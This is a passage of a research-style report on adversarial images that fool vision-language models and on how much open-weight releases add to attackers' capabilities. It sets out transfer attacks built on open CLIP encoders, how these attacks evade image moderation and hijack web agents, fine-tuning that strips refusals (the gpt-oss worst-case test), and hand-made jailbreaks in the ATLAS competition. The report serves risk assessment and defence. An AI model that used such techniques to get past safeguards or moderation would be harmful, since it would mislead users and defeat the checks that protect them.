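Much of the drop comes from a change in scoring. The 2025 headline figures came from a test on 100 pictures that counted any similarity rating above 0.3 as a success. Under the same scoring instructions, ratings from 0.3 to 0.5 mean that two descriptions are related "but not highly similar". Li and colleagues also tested 1,000 pictures and reported the results for several thresholds, which allows a fairer comparison. The table gives success rates in percent.

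| Developer and models | M-Attack, older model, ratings above 0.3 | M-Attack, older model, ratings above 0.5 | M-Attack, newer model, ratings above 0.5 | O-Attack, newer model, ratings above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o, then GPT-5.4 | 86.8 | 61.4 | 29.1 | 77.2 |
| Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash, then Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3 | 44.4 | 38.2 | 80.9 |
| Anthropic: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.4 | 5.5 | 42.8 | 81.6 |

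With the stricter threshold, M-Attack's rate on OpenAI's models fell by about half. It fell only slightly on Google's, and on Anthropic's it rose from 5.5 to 42.8 percent. The two studies may differ in other ways, such as the choice of target pictures, so these changes don't cleanly measure robustness. But they don't support the idea that newer models are generally harder to fool.

M-Attack became less effective on GPT models, but better methods then more than made up for the loss. On the ten commercial models, Nie and colleagues measured an average of 36.2 percent for M-Attack, 65.5 percent for its successor, M-Attack-V2, and 77.1 percent for O-Attack. Because O-Attack and M-Attack used identical encoders, O-Attack's advantage over M-Attack comes from a better search, not from any newly released model.

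The group behind M-Attack has also tested it on more recent models. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 method still succeeded 40 percent of the time on both GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and 85 percent on Claude Sonnet 5.5. M-Attack-V2 reached 61, 60 and 97 percent on the same three models. Comparing the two methods within this study is safer than comparing its percentages with those of Nie and colleagues, whose test may have been stricter or more lenient.

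In these later tests, researchers made new images with the old method rather than trying files saved from 2025. An image may well stop working when a company replaces its model, but an attacker can make another. O-Attack took about four minutes to make one on a single consumer graphics card.

For misperception, the record since 2025 gives little support to the claim that transferred attacks soon stop working, which defenders of open release can make in reply to the charge of permanent harm. Zhang and colleagues deliberately used a basic technique that researchers have known for about a decade, again with open CLIP encoders, and it worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They expect such techniques to keep working in the near future, since new defences have tended to fail once researchers designed attacks against them.

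### Harm to people who trust the answer

A wrong caption in a benchmark harms nobody, so Zhang and colleagues tested products that people already rely on to see whether altered pictures could produce answers that would mislead someone in practice.

Researchers altered eight photographs of well-documented events, including the moon landing and the September 11 attacks, and asked six models five times per photograph whether it was authentic. Claude Opus 4.6 called the events fake in 37.5 percent of its answers, GPT-5.4 in 67.5 percent, Grok 4.2 in 97.5 percent and a Gemini image model in 100 percent. The published results don't include rates for the unaltered photographs, but models would probably not call such famous pictures fake often.

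Other examples involved physical danger. The researchers altered a picture of an acne medicine that causes severe birth defects and asked whether it was safe during pregnancy. Five of six models said every time that it was, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the medicine. Grok also endorsed a post recommending foraged mushrooms, although the attached picture showed a death cap, which causes most fatal mushroom poisonings.

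An attacker can also damage someone's reputation. Zhang and colleagues altered photographs of ten celebrities and politicians to produce 90 images, each meant to make a model mistake one of the ten for another. Four models failed to recognise the real person in 84 to 96 percent of cases but named the intended one in only 22 to 54 percent, so hiding an identity is evidently easier than replacing it with a chosen one.

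The researchers left GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 out of that test because both decline to identify people from photographs. Such a policy can prevent some of the harm, even though refusal training in general does not, but it isn't dependable. When shown one altered screenshot of a news article, every model except Llama 4 Maverick identified the article's subject as Elon Musk in every attempt, although the headline gave the right name.

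The researchers chose many of these cases by hand to show the range of possible harm, so we can't infer from a single striking answer how often an ordinary attacker would succeed. They also report that visible writing makes a picture harder to disguise, and that the medicine packets needed a much larger alteration than ordinary photographs did. The changes aren't fully invisible, especially at high resolution. Long answers can also reveal the attack, as when Grok recommended a pair of worn-out, unbranded shoes but called them Air Jordans.

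That last weakness suggests a simple precaution, which is to have the model describe the picture before giving a verdict so that a user can compare the two. Merely giving the model more time to reason leaves the misreading in place. The precaution protects only people who read the description, and Zhang and colleagues recommend that platforms also limit the reach of AI verdicts or label them as possibly manipulated.

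Searching the web for confirmation may not help. In the same study, an altered picture of Donald Trump led Google's reverse image search to return results about Musk, so an assistant that checked the picture this way would find apparent support for its mistake.

### Moderation, shopping and web assistants

Platforms use vision-language models to decide which pictures to allow. Nie and colleagues found that their alterations made GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 miss most of the unsafe pictures they had previously caught.

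For moderation, the success rates with larger alterations are probably the relevant ones. An attacker trying to deceive a reader has to keep the change inconspicuous, but people who want to see forbidden material may not mind a faint pattern over it. The attacker can also prepare several versions and needs only one to pass. At a success rate of 47.7 percent, at least one of three independent attempts would succeed 86 percent of the time. Attempts with the same picture are unlikely to be fully independent, so the true figure would be lower, but a filter that stops half of such images offers little protection against a persistent attacker.

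Platforms can also use human reviewers and user reports, which still work because the alteration leaves the content recognisable to people. A platform that relies on a single vision-language model lacks these checks.

Shopping assistants face a similar problem because sellers supply the pictures. Zhang and colleagues showed six models a $440 watch and a $50 one, and all six recommended the more expensive watch. After the researchers altered the picture of the cheap watch to resemble a luxury brand, all six recommended that one instead. They also replaced one smartwatch in a screenshot of search results with an altered picture of a toy watch made of candy. Given the screenshot, ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser assistant, recommended the toy as "more premium" than its competitors.

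The risk grows when an assistant can act as well as advise. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) tested two web agents, programs that use a model to operate websites, on 13 public shopping, accommodation and service sites. The researchers replaced one picture on a page with an altered version, only in their own browser, and left everything else unchanged. The tests used open models, most of them small, so they are weaker evidence about commercial assistants than the Atlas example.

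Attackers can also manipulate web agents with content that anyone could see. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tested deceptive elements such as pop-ups on 360 pages and found that current defences remain vulnerable. Attacks that worked on one agent also worked on others without adjustment. The agent reads the deceptive content correctly, so better perception alone wouldn't protect it. Asking the user to confirm a purchase, with the product picture and price on screen, would help against both deceptive content and altered images.

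*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) includes a more serious example, in which a model describes a military tank as an ambulance. The researchers worked with open models and altered the image file directly. An adversary can easily do that with a picture posted online, but would find it much harder to alter what an army's own camera records. The most exposed systems accept pictures from strangers and act on the model's answer before anyone checks it.

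### Incidents outside the laboratory

No one outside research is confirmed to have used a gradient-optimized image to mislead a deployed vision-language model. Zhang and colleagues showed that such an attack is possible by testing real products, including Grok on X. They wrote in May 2026 that altered images had mostly remained a "theoretical curiosity", and discussed what platforms should do if attacks like theirs "start appearing in the wild". They had reported their findings to xAI, which operates Grok, on February 3 and received no response.

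Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that people who attack machine-learning systems in practice use simple tactics. In slides for a 2023 talk on the work, Apruzzese described searching the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, for attackers who had computed gradients. This earlier search also found no evidence of real incidents. It took place before people commonly asked chatbots to check photographs or choose products, so attackers had less to gain from fooling a model than they do now.

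Simple tactics may still be enough for most purposes. Without an encoder or a graphics card, someone spreading a false story can put a misleading caption on a genuine photograph, and a dishonest seller can write fake reviews.

The lack of reports is fairly good evidence that these attacks aren't yet causing large-scale harm, but it is weak evidence against occasional use. A victim would see an ordinary-looking picture and a confident wrong answer, and would probably blame the model. Platforms would be more likely to find such attacks if they kept the pictures that led to serious errors and checked them for alterations.

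## How much does one more open release add?

Researchers used encoders that anyone can already download to make the altered pictures that fool today's closed models. Withholding a new model because of such attacks makes sense only if the model would add to what attackers can do with those encoders. When Nie and colleagues added a fourth encoder to their three, the success rate rose by less than one percentage point. A release could matter much more if the new model closely resembles a closed one, or if companies build it into their own products.

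### The gain from one more surrogate

Liu and colleagues measured how the success of misperception attacks grows with the number of surrogates. They gathered 64 open image classifiers and drew random sets of different sizes from them. For each set, they altered 100 photographs so that every classifier in it would report a chosen object, such as a cat or a ship, and then showed the pictures to classifiers outside the collection. Each doubling of the number of surrogates added roughly the same number of percentage points, so they fitted the formula

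S(T) = a log T + C

where S is the success rate, T is the number of surrogates, and a and C are constants. The value of a depends on the design of the target model, while C also varies with the settings of the attack.

The contribution of one more surrogate is the difference between two neighbouring values:

S(T + 1) − S(T) = a log(1 + 1/T)

With natural logarithms, this is close to a/T when T is large. If each doubling adds g points, the gain equals g × log₂(1 + 1/T). The table uses an illustrative g of 10.

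| Surrogates already available | Points added by one more |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 1.7 |
| 16 | 0.9 |
| 32 | 0.4 |
| 64 | 0.2 |

An attacker with 64 surrogates would need another 64 to gain the 10 points that the second one added.

Liu and colleagues also proved a theorem with a similar implication. It assumes that the surrogates are independent random draws from the population of models the attacker wants to fool. When the number of surrogates, T, is large, the gap between the attack's average loss and the lowest achievable loss shrinks in proportion to 1/T. One more surrogate then closes 1/(T + 1) of the remaining gap, or 1.5 percent when T is 64. The researchers warn that the theorem doesn't directly explain their measurements, because their classifiers weren't independent. All of them had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

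The fitted formula can't hold all the way to a 100 percent success rate. If one surrogate gave a success rate of 20 percent and each doubling added 10 points, the line would reach 100 percent at 256 models, so the real curve would have to flatten before then. The measured rates also typically differed from the fitted lines by about 5 or 6 points, judging by the errors that Liu and colleagues report, so an effect of 0.2 points is far too small to see in such data. The 0.2-point figure is an average implied by the shape of the curve, and nobody has measured it for a particular model.

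New releases aren't random draws either. Zhao and colleagues started with encoders from three families and found that the choice of surrogates mattered. They dropped a large DINOv2 encoder and BLIP-2 because attacks built on them transferred poorly. They kept four CLIP encoders that divide pictures into patches of different sizes, because transfer between encoders with different patch sizes was hardest. A new model may therefore add nothing if attackers would discard it, or more than the formula predicts if it resembles targets that the existing encoders represent badly.

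Attackers also need a suitable search method to benefit from many surrogates. When Liu and colleagues simply averaged the gradients of more and more classifiers, the gradients increasingly cancelled and the search stalled. The steady gain per doubling appeared only with methods designed to reduce this cancellation.

All of this concerns misperception. For jailbreak images, Schaeffer and colleagues found that increasing the number of surrogate models from one to eight made no difference to how well the attack worked on unrelated models.

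### Surrogate counts on current models

Liu and colleagues repeated their test on commercial vision-language models, using up to 12 CLIP-type encoders as surrogates. With the usual limit on how much the picture could change, GPT-4o's descriptions mentioned the attacker's chosen object 86 percent of the time on average, ranging from 52 percent for cars to 99 percent for cats. With half that limit, the average was 47 percent. If each doubling of surrogates adds 10 points, an attacker would need about 15 times as many to make up the difference. How visible the change can be therefore matters far more than whether one more encoder is available.

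Nie and colleagues varied the number of encoders in O-Attack and tested the results on six models, four of them closed. The lowest average success rate they report for a single encoder is 60.0 percent. Three encoders gave 81.4 percent and four gave 82.2 percent. If success followed a logarithmic curve through the one-encoder and three-encoder figures, the fourth encoder would add 5.6 points, but it added 0.8.

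Even that gain may be due to chance. The rates with four encoders are all whole percentages, which suggests that each model was tested on about 100 pairs of pictures. The rate on GPT-5.4 rose by 4.8 points, while the rate on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fell by 2.9. The fourth encoder also had the same design as one of the first three and differed mainly in its training data, so it may have added little. A less similar encoder might have helped more.

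*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), which studies altered images that get AI agents to ignore price limits, reports a similar pattern for attacks on GPT-4o. Attacks built on one open vision-language model succeeded 13 or 16 percent of the time, depending on the model. Using both models raised the rate to 41 percent, adding a third raised it to 43, and adding a fourth raised it to 45. These figures are rounded and presented as descriptive, so they are weak evidence on their own. Like the O-Attack results, though, they suggest that the gains can shrink faster than Liu's formula predicts.

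Better search methods have helped attackers more than additional encoders have. O-Attack beat M-Attack using the same three encoders. It also beat MPCAttack, which added DINOv2 and a small InternVL3 model to those encoders. On the same six target models, O-Attack succeeded 81.4 percent of the time and MPCAttack 69.7 percent. The extra models may still have helped, since the methods differ in several ways, but they didn't make up for MPCAttack's weaker search.

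### How old the surrogates are

O-Attack uses encoders from 2021 and 2022, while the models it fooled include several from 2026. In the names below, the letter indicates the encoder's size and the number is the width of each image patch in pixels.

| Encoder | Developer | Released | Role in O-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | January 2021 | Standard set of three |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | July 2021 | Standard set of three |
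| CLIP ViT-g/14 | LAION | September 2022 | Standard set of three |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, trained on LAION's data | LAION | September 2022 | Optional fourth |

LAION is a non-profit that publishes open datasets and models. Beaumont (2022), in *Large Scale OpenCLIP*, announced its two encoders in the table.

Keeping a new vision-language model private would not remove any of these files from circulation. The page with OpenAI's *Model Card* for ViT-B/32 recorded 23.7 million downloads in one month in mid-2026, while the page for LAION's *Model Card for CLIP ViT-g/14* shows only 22,707 in a month. These figures are not counts of people or products, because one automated system can download the same file repeatedly. But even the smaller figure is too large for anyone to collect all the copies.

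An early refusal to publish might have had more effect, because one release can help produce others. Beaumont writes that LAION used OpenAI's ViT-B/32 to filter the web data for its dataset of 5.8 billion image-text pairs. LAION then trained ViT-g/14 on part of that dataset. OpenAI's release therefore gave attackers more than one surrogate, although LAION might have found another way to filter the data.

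Training a substitute also became fairly cheap. Beaumont reports that a shortened training run produced a weaker ViT-g/14 in 10,000 chip-hours. It classified 68 percent of ImageNet pictures correctly without training on that task, compared with 76.6 percent for the published version. At Seger and colleagues' 2023 price of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $20,000, excluding staff, failed attempts and data assembly. Nobody has shown that the weaker encoder would be an equally good surrogate. Still, withholding one encoder would probably have delayed determined attackers more than it stopped them.

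New encoders could become more valuable to attackers if closed developers moved to designs that the old encoders approximate poorly. In a preliminary test in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, attacks succeeded 82 percent of the time on a CLIP encoder, 52 percent on EVA-CLIP, 45 percent on SigLIP and 39 percent on InternViT. If a closed model used a very different encoder, the first similar one that anyone published might help as much as the second surrogate in the formula, rather than the sixty-fifth. A release's value to attackers depends on how many useful surrogates already exist for a particular target. The O-Attack results suggest that the old CLIP encoders remain useful against most current closed models.

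### Close relatives of a closed model

A company might publish a small model that shares an encoder or much of its training with a closed product. Attack images made on one model work on nearly identical models, and Wang and colleagues got high success rates on fine-tuned versions of the model they had attacked. These experiments used only open models. They show that a close relationship between models can make a large difference to how well attacks transfer, but not how closely any company's open and closed models are related.

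Such a release could turn a jailbreak that almost never transfers into one that often does. A relative has less room to improve misperception attacks. O-Attack's average success rate on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok is already 81 percent, so even a perfect surrogate could add only 19 points. When the limit on alterations is halved, the average on the same models falls to about 50 percent, so a perfect surrogate could add about 50 points. A relative would therefore be most useful to an attacker who needs the change to be hard to see.

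A direct test would be to attack a closed model, such as Google's Gemini, with images optimized on the same company's open model, such as Gemma, and with images optimized on equally capable open models from other companies. If the images from the company's own open model worked much better, the company could train a separate encoder for that model. That would probably reduce the transfer of jailbreaks, but it would do little against misperception attacks, which already work between separately trained encoders.

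Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers, can also create related models. The developer may do this without the permission of the other model's owner. Zou and colleagues suggested that distillation explains why text attacks developed on Vicuna worked on GPT-3.5.

Even if this explanation is right about text, it may not extend to images. A model that copies another's written answers can still have a completely different encoder and connector. According to Gupta and colleagues, jailbreak images fail to transfer because models represent images differently. Training on written answers need not remove those differences. The risk would be greater if the developer also trained the new encoder to reproduce the closed model's internal numbers, but outsiders normally can't see them.

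### Larger surrogates

Publishing a very large vision-language model could add more risk than publishing another small one, if Cui and colleagues are right that larger surrogates would produce better jailbreak images against the biggest closed models.

But attackers already have large models. Anyone can download the version of Qwen 3.5 that Nie and colleagues tested, which has 397 billion weights. A new model of similar size would matter only if it were a better surrogate. Size alone doesn't determine how good a surrogate is, at least for misperception, since O-Attack's largest image encoder has only about a billion weights. Among three open vision-language models that Liu and colleagues used as targets, the smallest, Phi-3-vision, was the hardest to fool.

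Attacking a large model also takes a lot of computing power, because the attacker has to store the model in memory and compute a gradient through it at every step of the search. Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, and conclude that well-resourced actors pose most of the risk of misuse. The same requirements probably limit who can use these models as surrogates. However, one well-resourced group could make a jailbreak image that works for many requests and share the file with everyone else.

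No experiment has yet compared surrogates of very different sizes, such as 7 billion and 400 billion weights, using the same attack on the same closed model. The case for treating a large model as an especially dangerous surrogate is therefore extrapolated from small ones.

### Open safety classifiers

A safety classifier is a model that checks an AI system's inputs or outputs and blocks material that breaks the rules. If a company publishes the classifier used in its closed product, an attacker can compute exactly how to change a forbidden picture so that the classifier accepts it. This follows from how gradients work, but how much it matters in practice depends on how well attackers can do without the classifier's weights.

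Attackers can already evade image moderation very well without the target model's gradients. Nie and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to identify pictures of illegal activity, violence, sexual content and shocking scenes. Altering the images with O-Attack, which used neither model's gradients, reduced the average detection rate from 76.3 to 9.1 percent on GPT-5.5 and from 65.7 to 1.0 percent on Claude. Exact gradients could therefore have lowered detection by at most another 9.1 points on GPT-5.5 and 1 point on Claude. They might help more when the alterations must be smaller, or against a specialized classifier that is harder to fool than a general-purpose model.

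An attacker who wants a jailbreak has a harder task, because the image has to pass the classifier and also make the main model comply. Publishing the classifier helps only with the first part, so the attack still fails if the main model resists images made on open surrogates. The release adds more risk if attackers can already get past the main model and the classifier is stopping them.

A company could fine-tune a private copy of its published classifier, so that gradients computed on the public version no longer match those of the version it uses. But Wang and colleagues showed that attackers can design images that still fool a model after fine-tuning, so this protection is unreliable. Using a second classifier with a separately trained encoder would protect better against attacks tailored to the first, though images that fool many encoders could still pass both. The company also has to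 consider smaller platforms, which may have no good classifier unless somebody publishes one.

### Open models inside other companies' products

When a company uses an open-weight model unchanged in a product, an attacker can compute the product's exact gradients and doesn't need a jailbreak to transfer from another model. In the experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues, jailbreaks optimized on the target model worked every time, while those transferred from other models almost never did. Access to the target itself therefore helps an attacker much more than adding a 65th surrogate to a set of 64.

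Four of the ten models that Nie and colleagues class as commercial and frontier are open-weight: Qwen 3.5, Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.6V and MiMo V2.5. O-Attack succeeded on them 62 to 85 percent of the time, although the researchers made the images using only CLIP encoders. MiMo V2.5 had the lowest rate, 62.3 percent. An attacker who used MiMo's own gradients could raise that rate by up to 38 percentage points, and would probably achieve much of that increase, because direct image attacks on smaller open models have almost always succeeded.

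The added risk depends on the number of people exposed as well as the gain in attack success rate. Suppose, as an illustration, that releasing a model raises the success rate by 38 points for products built on it, which have a million users, and by 0.2 points for unrelated closed products with 100 million users. If every user encounters one attack, that adds 380,000 successful attacks in the first group and 200,000 in the second. A model that many companies adopt can therefore create more risk for its own users than for everyone else.

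Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications rely on a few open models, they share those models' weaknesses and can fail together. This is plausible, but Tse and colleagues don't measure how many products share a model or how often one attack works on several of them. A company's own filters, instructions and fine-tuning may also stop an attack that works on the original model.

Sharing only an encoder is less dangerous than sharing the whole model. CLIP encoders have spread widely, and by 2022 developers had built them into image generators such as DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, according to The Decoder's *New CLIP model aims to make Stable Diffusion even better*. But in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments, sharing an encoder wasn't enough to make jailbreak images transfer. It may help with misperception, where an attacker only has to change what the encoder represents. Of the 24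 models, O-Attack fooled LLaVA-1.6, which has a CLIP encoder, most often, at 95.5 percent. DeepSeek-VL2, which has a SigLIP encoder, came close at 95.1 percent, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of sharing CLIP.

The marginal risk to these products also depends on what the companies would use if the developer didn't publish. A company that would otherwise build on another open model would be just as exposed to exact gradients. The new release might even reduce the number of products that one image can attack, by dividing companies among more models. It adds this kind of exposure when it leads companies to switch from a closed model to an open one, or to build products they would not otherwise have built. Download counts can't distinguish these cases, so a developer would have to ask its prospective users which model they would choose instead.

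## Gradient attacks compared with fine-tuning, hand-made attacks and repeated queries

Someone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it until it stops refusing, so optimizing an image with gradients adds almost nothing to what they can already do with their own copy. People attacking a closed model can write prompts by hand or have a program try thousands of variations. Image gradients have added little to hand-made jailbreaks of closed models, but they are hard to replace when an altered picture has to look normal.

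An attacker's choice of method depends on skill and money. Tse and colleagues divide potential misusers into four groups. Ordinary users don't modify the weights and rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine. Professional teams can retrain a whole model and build agents around it. Well-resourced actors have money, data and computing power comparable to an AI developer's.

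### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released its two open-weight gpt-oss language models in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that developers usually report how often a model refuses unsafe requests. These figures don't cover the versions that attackers could make from the released model.

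The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the ability to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss to comply with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model could keep its scores on general benchmarks. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity.

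The biology scores rose substantially. On a set of written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the altered version scored above an approximate expert baseline of 20 percent. The altered version still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the loss of refusals, which exposed abilities the model already had, and to a web browsing tool, which gave it access to information already online.

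Training gpt-oss on 264 practice cybersecurity challenges raised its score on professional-level challenges by less than the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, where a model had to carry out an attack from start to finish, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals for the training to remove.

OpenAI mainly compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that it had judged to be below "High" capability. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. On four tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the two models performed about equally. The study's headline claim that gpt-oss underperformed o3 therefore fits OpenAI's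 own biology results better than the SecureBio results.

The altered gpt-oss model was generally better at biology than the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3, though often by small margins. On SecureBio's tests it scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. The researchers had not fine-tuned the other three models, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to what open-weight models could already do.

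According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the release decision depended on two questions. One was whether attackers could fine-tune the model to High capability, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the company's own training methods had not brought it to that level. The other was whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. On most tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues write that their results "contributed to our decision to release the model".

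The test shows what one strong team achieved, so a better-equipped attacker might go further. Wallace and colleagues used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and they did not try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome, although SecureBio's involvement reduces that concern. The comparison is also dated, because the open models of late 2026 are far more capable than those of August 2025. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High capability if progress continued.

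### The missing test of a multimodal model

gpt-oss takes only text, so the test did not examine what a hostile developer could do with a model that reads images. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, published in March 2026, lists gpt-oss as the only frontier open-weight model known to its researchers for which a developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release.

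The closest multimodal case is a model of 816 billion weights that Meta released in October, which handles both images and text. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says Meta gave the model extra safety training because it was releasing the weights. It also reports strong safeguards and says the model met the thresholds in Meta's own framework. The announcement doesn't mention hostile fine-tuning, but it refers readers to a model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report. Without a fine-tuning test, strong safeguards in the released version are little evidence of how the model will behave after someone has tampered with it.

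Images could change the result of such a test. Someone might show a model a photograph of a failed experiment and ask what went wrong, which a text-only model can't help with directly. OpenAI's usual biology tests include one on troubleshooting virology with images. A text-only release may eventually need an image test too, since Lee and colleagues enabled a large language model to read images by training only a small connector.

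Testing a model with hostile fine-tuning would still not measure the danger to people who use products built on it. To measure that danger, testers have to keep the weights fixed and optimize pictures against them. A model could pass one test and fail the other if, for example, it had no useful information about weapons but identified a poisonous mushroom as edible.

### How long safeguards survive tampering

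Someone who tampers with a model usually wants it to comply with harmful requests and remain useful. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) therefore counts a defence as successful if it prevents either outcome, for example by making the altered model incoherent. The attacker holds the weights and chooses the training data, the settings and the number of updates.

Defences have performed much worse when outsiders tested them than when their inventors did. Inventors often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, the best defences tested by other teams withstood only several hundred steps, where a step is one update of the weights. Many safeguards fail within dozens of steps. Methods that hold out longer tend to reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency,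 which makes them unattractive to the developer.

*TamperBench* (2026) takes the same estimate of several hundred steps from earlier work, so it doesn't independently confirm the figure. It introduces a common set of tests and applies them to 21 open-weight language models under nine kinds of tampering. Common tests should make it harder for a defence to look strong merely because its inventors chose a weak attack.

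Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning. This figure can't be converted directly into a number of steps, because one step may use many examples and training may repeat examples. Both figures are small by the standards of AI training.

Better defences against fine-tuning might not raise its cost much. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, though it leaves open whether collecting suitable training data could be a more serious obstacle. Schaeffer and colleagues needed up to 500 steps to make a jailbreak image, and Qi and colleagues used 5,000. The two kinds of step take different amounts of compute, but fine-tuning doesn't look harder, and the fine-tuned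 model answers all requests without a special image.

Most people still can't fine-tune the largest models, but running them is becoming easier. Meta says two high-end desktop computers, with 512 gigabytes of memory each, can run Muse Spark Open. If one professional team removed the safeguards and posted the altered weights, a determined hobbyist could run the altered model at home.

Tampering also becomes more harmful as models improve. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous capability more in larger models. A safeguard that costs $50 to remove may be acceptable on a weak model but not on one that could help someone make a weapon.

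Removing dangerous material from the training data has generally held up better than training a model to refuse, but the gpt-oss test is a counterexample. OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology-related data before training gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues found that it performed about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. Halving the data is a mild measure, so more thorough filtering might have worked. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* suggests that the results depend on how developers filter the data. It also warns that a model without knowledge of a subject can still use a textbook or paper that someone gives it.

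### Misuse of modified image generators

The clearest evidence of real harm from tampering concerns image generators, which produce pictures instead of reading them. Modified open-weight generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Bengio and colleagues report this, as does *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, which cites later research and 2024 work by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such material from the internet. The two reports share several contributors, including Bengio, so their agreement adds little to the underlying evidence.

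These offenders didn't need an optimized input because they could use models that someone had altered to produce the material on request. Optimized images have no comparable record of real harm. The generators show that people alter open models for serious crimes and share the results, though not how often people will misuse models that read images.

According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, thousands of open text models exist in versions fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. This figure measures availability, not harm, since someone may want a model that never refuses in order to write violent fiction or study extremist language.

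### Which gradient helps someone who holds the weights

Whether gradient access matters for direct misuse depends on the type of gradient. Weight gradients made possible both the hostile versions of gpt-oss and the models fine-tuned for abuse. Image gradients can help someone extract knowledge a model already has, but not add new knowledge to it.

People can tamper with a model without using even the weight gradient, for example by merging it with another model or deleting some of its weights. The danger comes from control over the weights, which provides gradients among other things.

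A jailbreak image that someone else optimized on the downloadable weights could still help a person who can't run or alter the model. Several companies host Muse Spark Open, and their customers ordinarily can't change the model. A customer could upload the image to the hosted copy if the host's filters let it through. This advantage is narrow, because the customer might instead find a written jailbreak or a host that offers a version without safeguards.

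### Hand-made attacks in the ATLAS competition

In the studies that made a comparison, jailbreak images raised success rates on leading closed models by at most about two percentage points. People can do well without optimization, as a 2025 competition called ATLAS showed. *Pushing the Limits of Safety* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how 86 teams in the competition tried to get harmful answers from vision-language models by combining pictures with text.

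In the first phase, teams had full access to the weights of two open models, Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2-8B, and could use any method. The 20 best teams qualified for a second phase, which had harder requests and added a third model whose weights they did not have. A language model judged the answers, and a team's score was its average attack success rate across the target models. The table shows the teams that finished in the top three in either phase.

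| Team | First phase: rank and score | Second phase: rank and score |
|---|---|---|
| team_palm17 | 1st, 96.95 | 9th, 66.22 |
| team_smarttack | 2nd, 95.56 | 6th, 80.89 |
| Renaissance | 3rd, 94.17 | 8th, 66.67 |
| SuperIdol'smile | 6th, 85.28 | 2nd, 89.33 |
| MR-CAS | 9th, 81.11 | 3rd, 89.11 |
| You are the challenger | 15th, 66.67 | 1st, 93.56 |

The team that won the second phase relied on images its members designed by hand and on written prompts, although it could have used the open models' gradients. Its method also worked well on the model whose weights it lacked. If its score of 93.56 is a plain average of three success rates, the rate on that model was at least 3 × 93.56 − 200, or about 81 percent, because the rates on the two open models could not exceed 100 percent each.

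Each team in the competition chose its own approach and could revise it between phases, as the winner did, so the results are not a controlled comparison of methods. The average score of the listed teams fell from 75 in the first phase to 61 in the second, but the organizers had changed the requests as well as the targets, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of the missing weights. The result for the third model is consistent with the finding by Cui and colleagues that hand-made images did about as well as optimized ones on most open models, but it doesn't show how the same attack would fare on GPT-5 or Claude.

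*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) compared human red-teamers, who attack models to test them, with automated attacks, some of which used gradients. It found that attackers who adapt to a defence can get past it. Gradients are therefore one of several ways to get past a model's safeguards.

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) says, however, that human red-teaming rarely happens at large scale outside industry because it costs too much. ATLAS kept its costs down by offering only $2,500 in total prizes, but most of the teams were in effect working for nothing. The cost is also a bigger problem for defenders than for attackers, because a company wants to find as many weaknesses as it can, while a criminal needs only one that works and may be able to copy it from a website.

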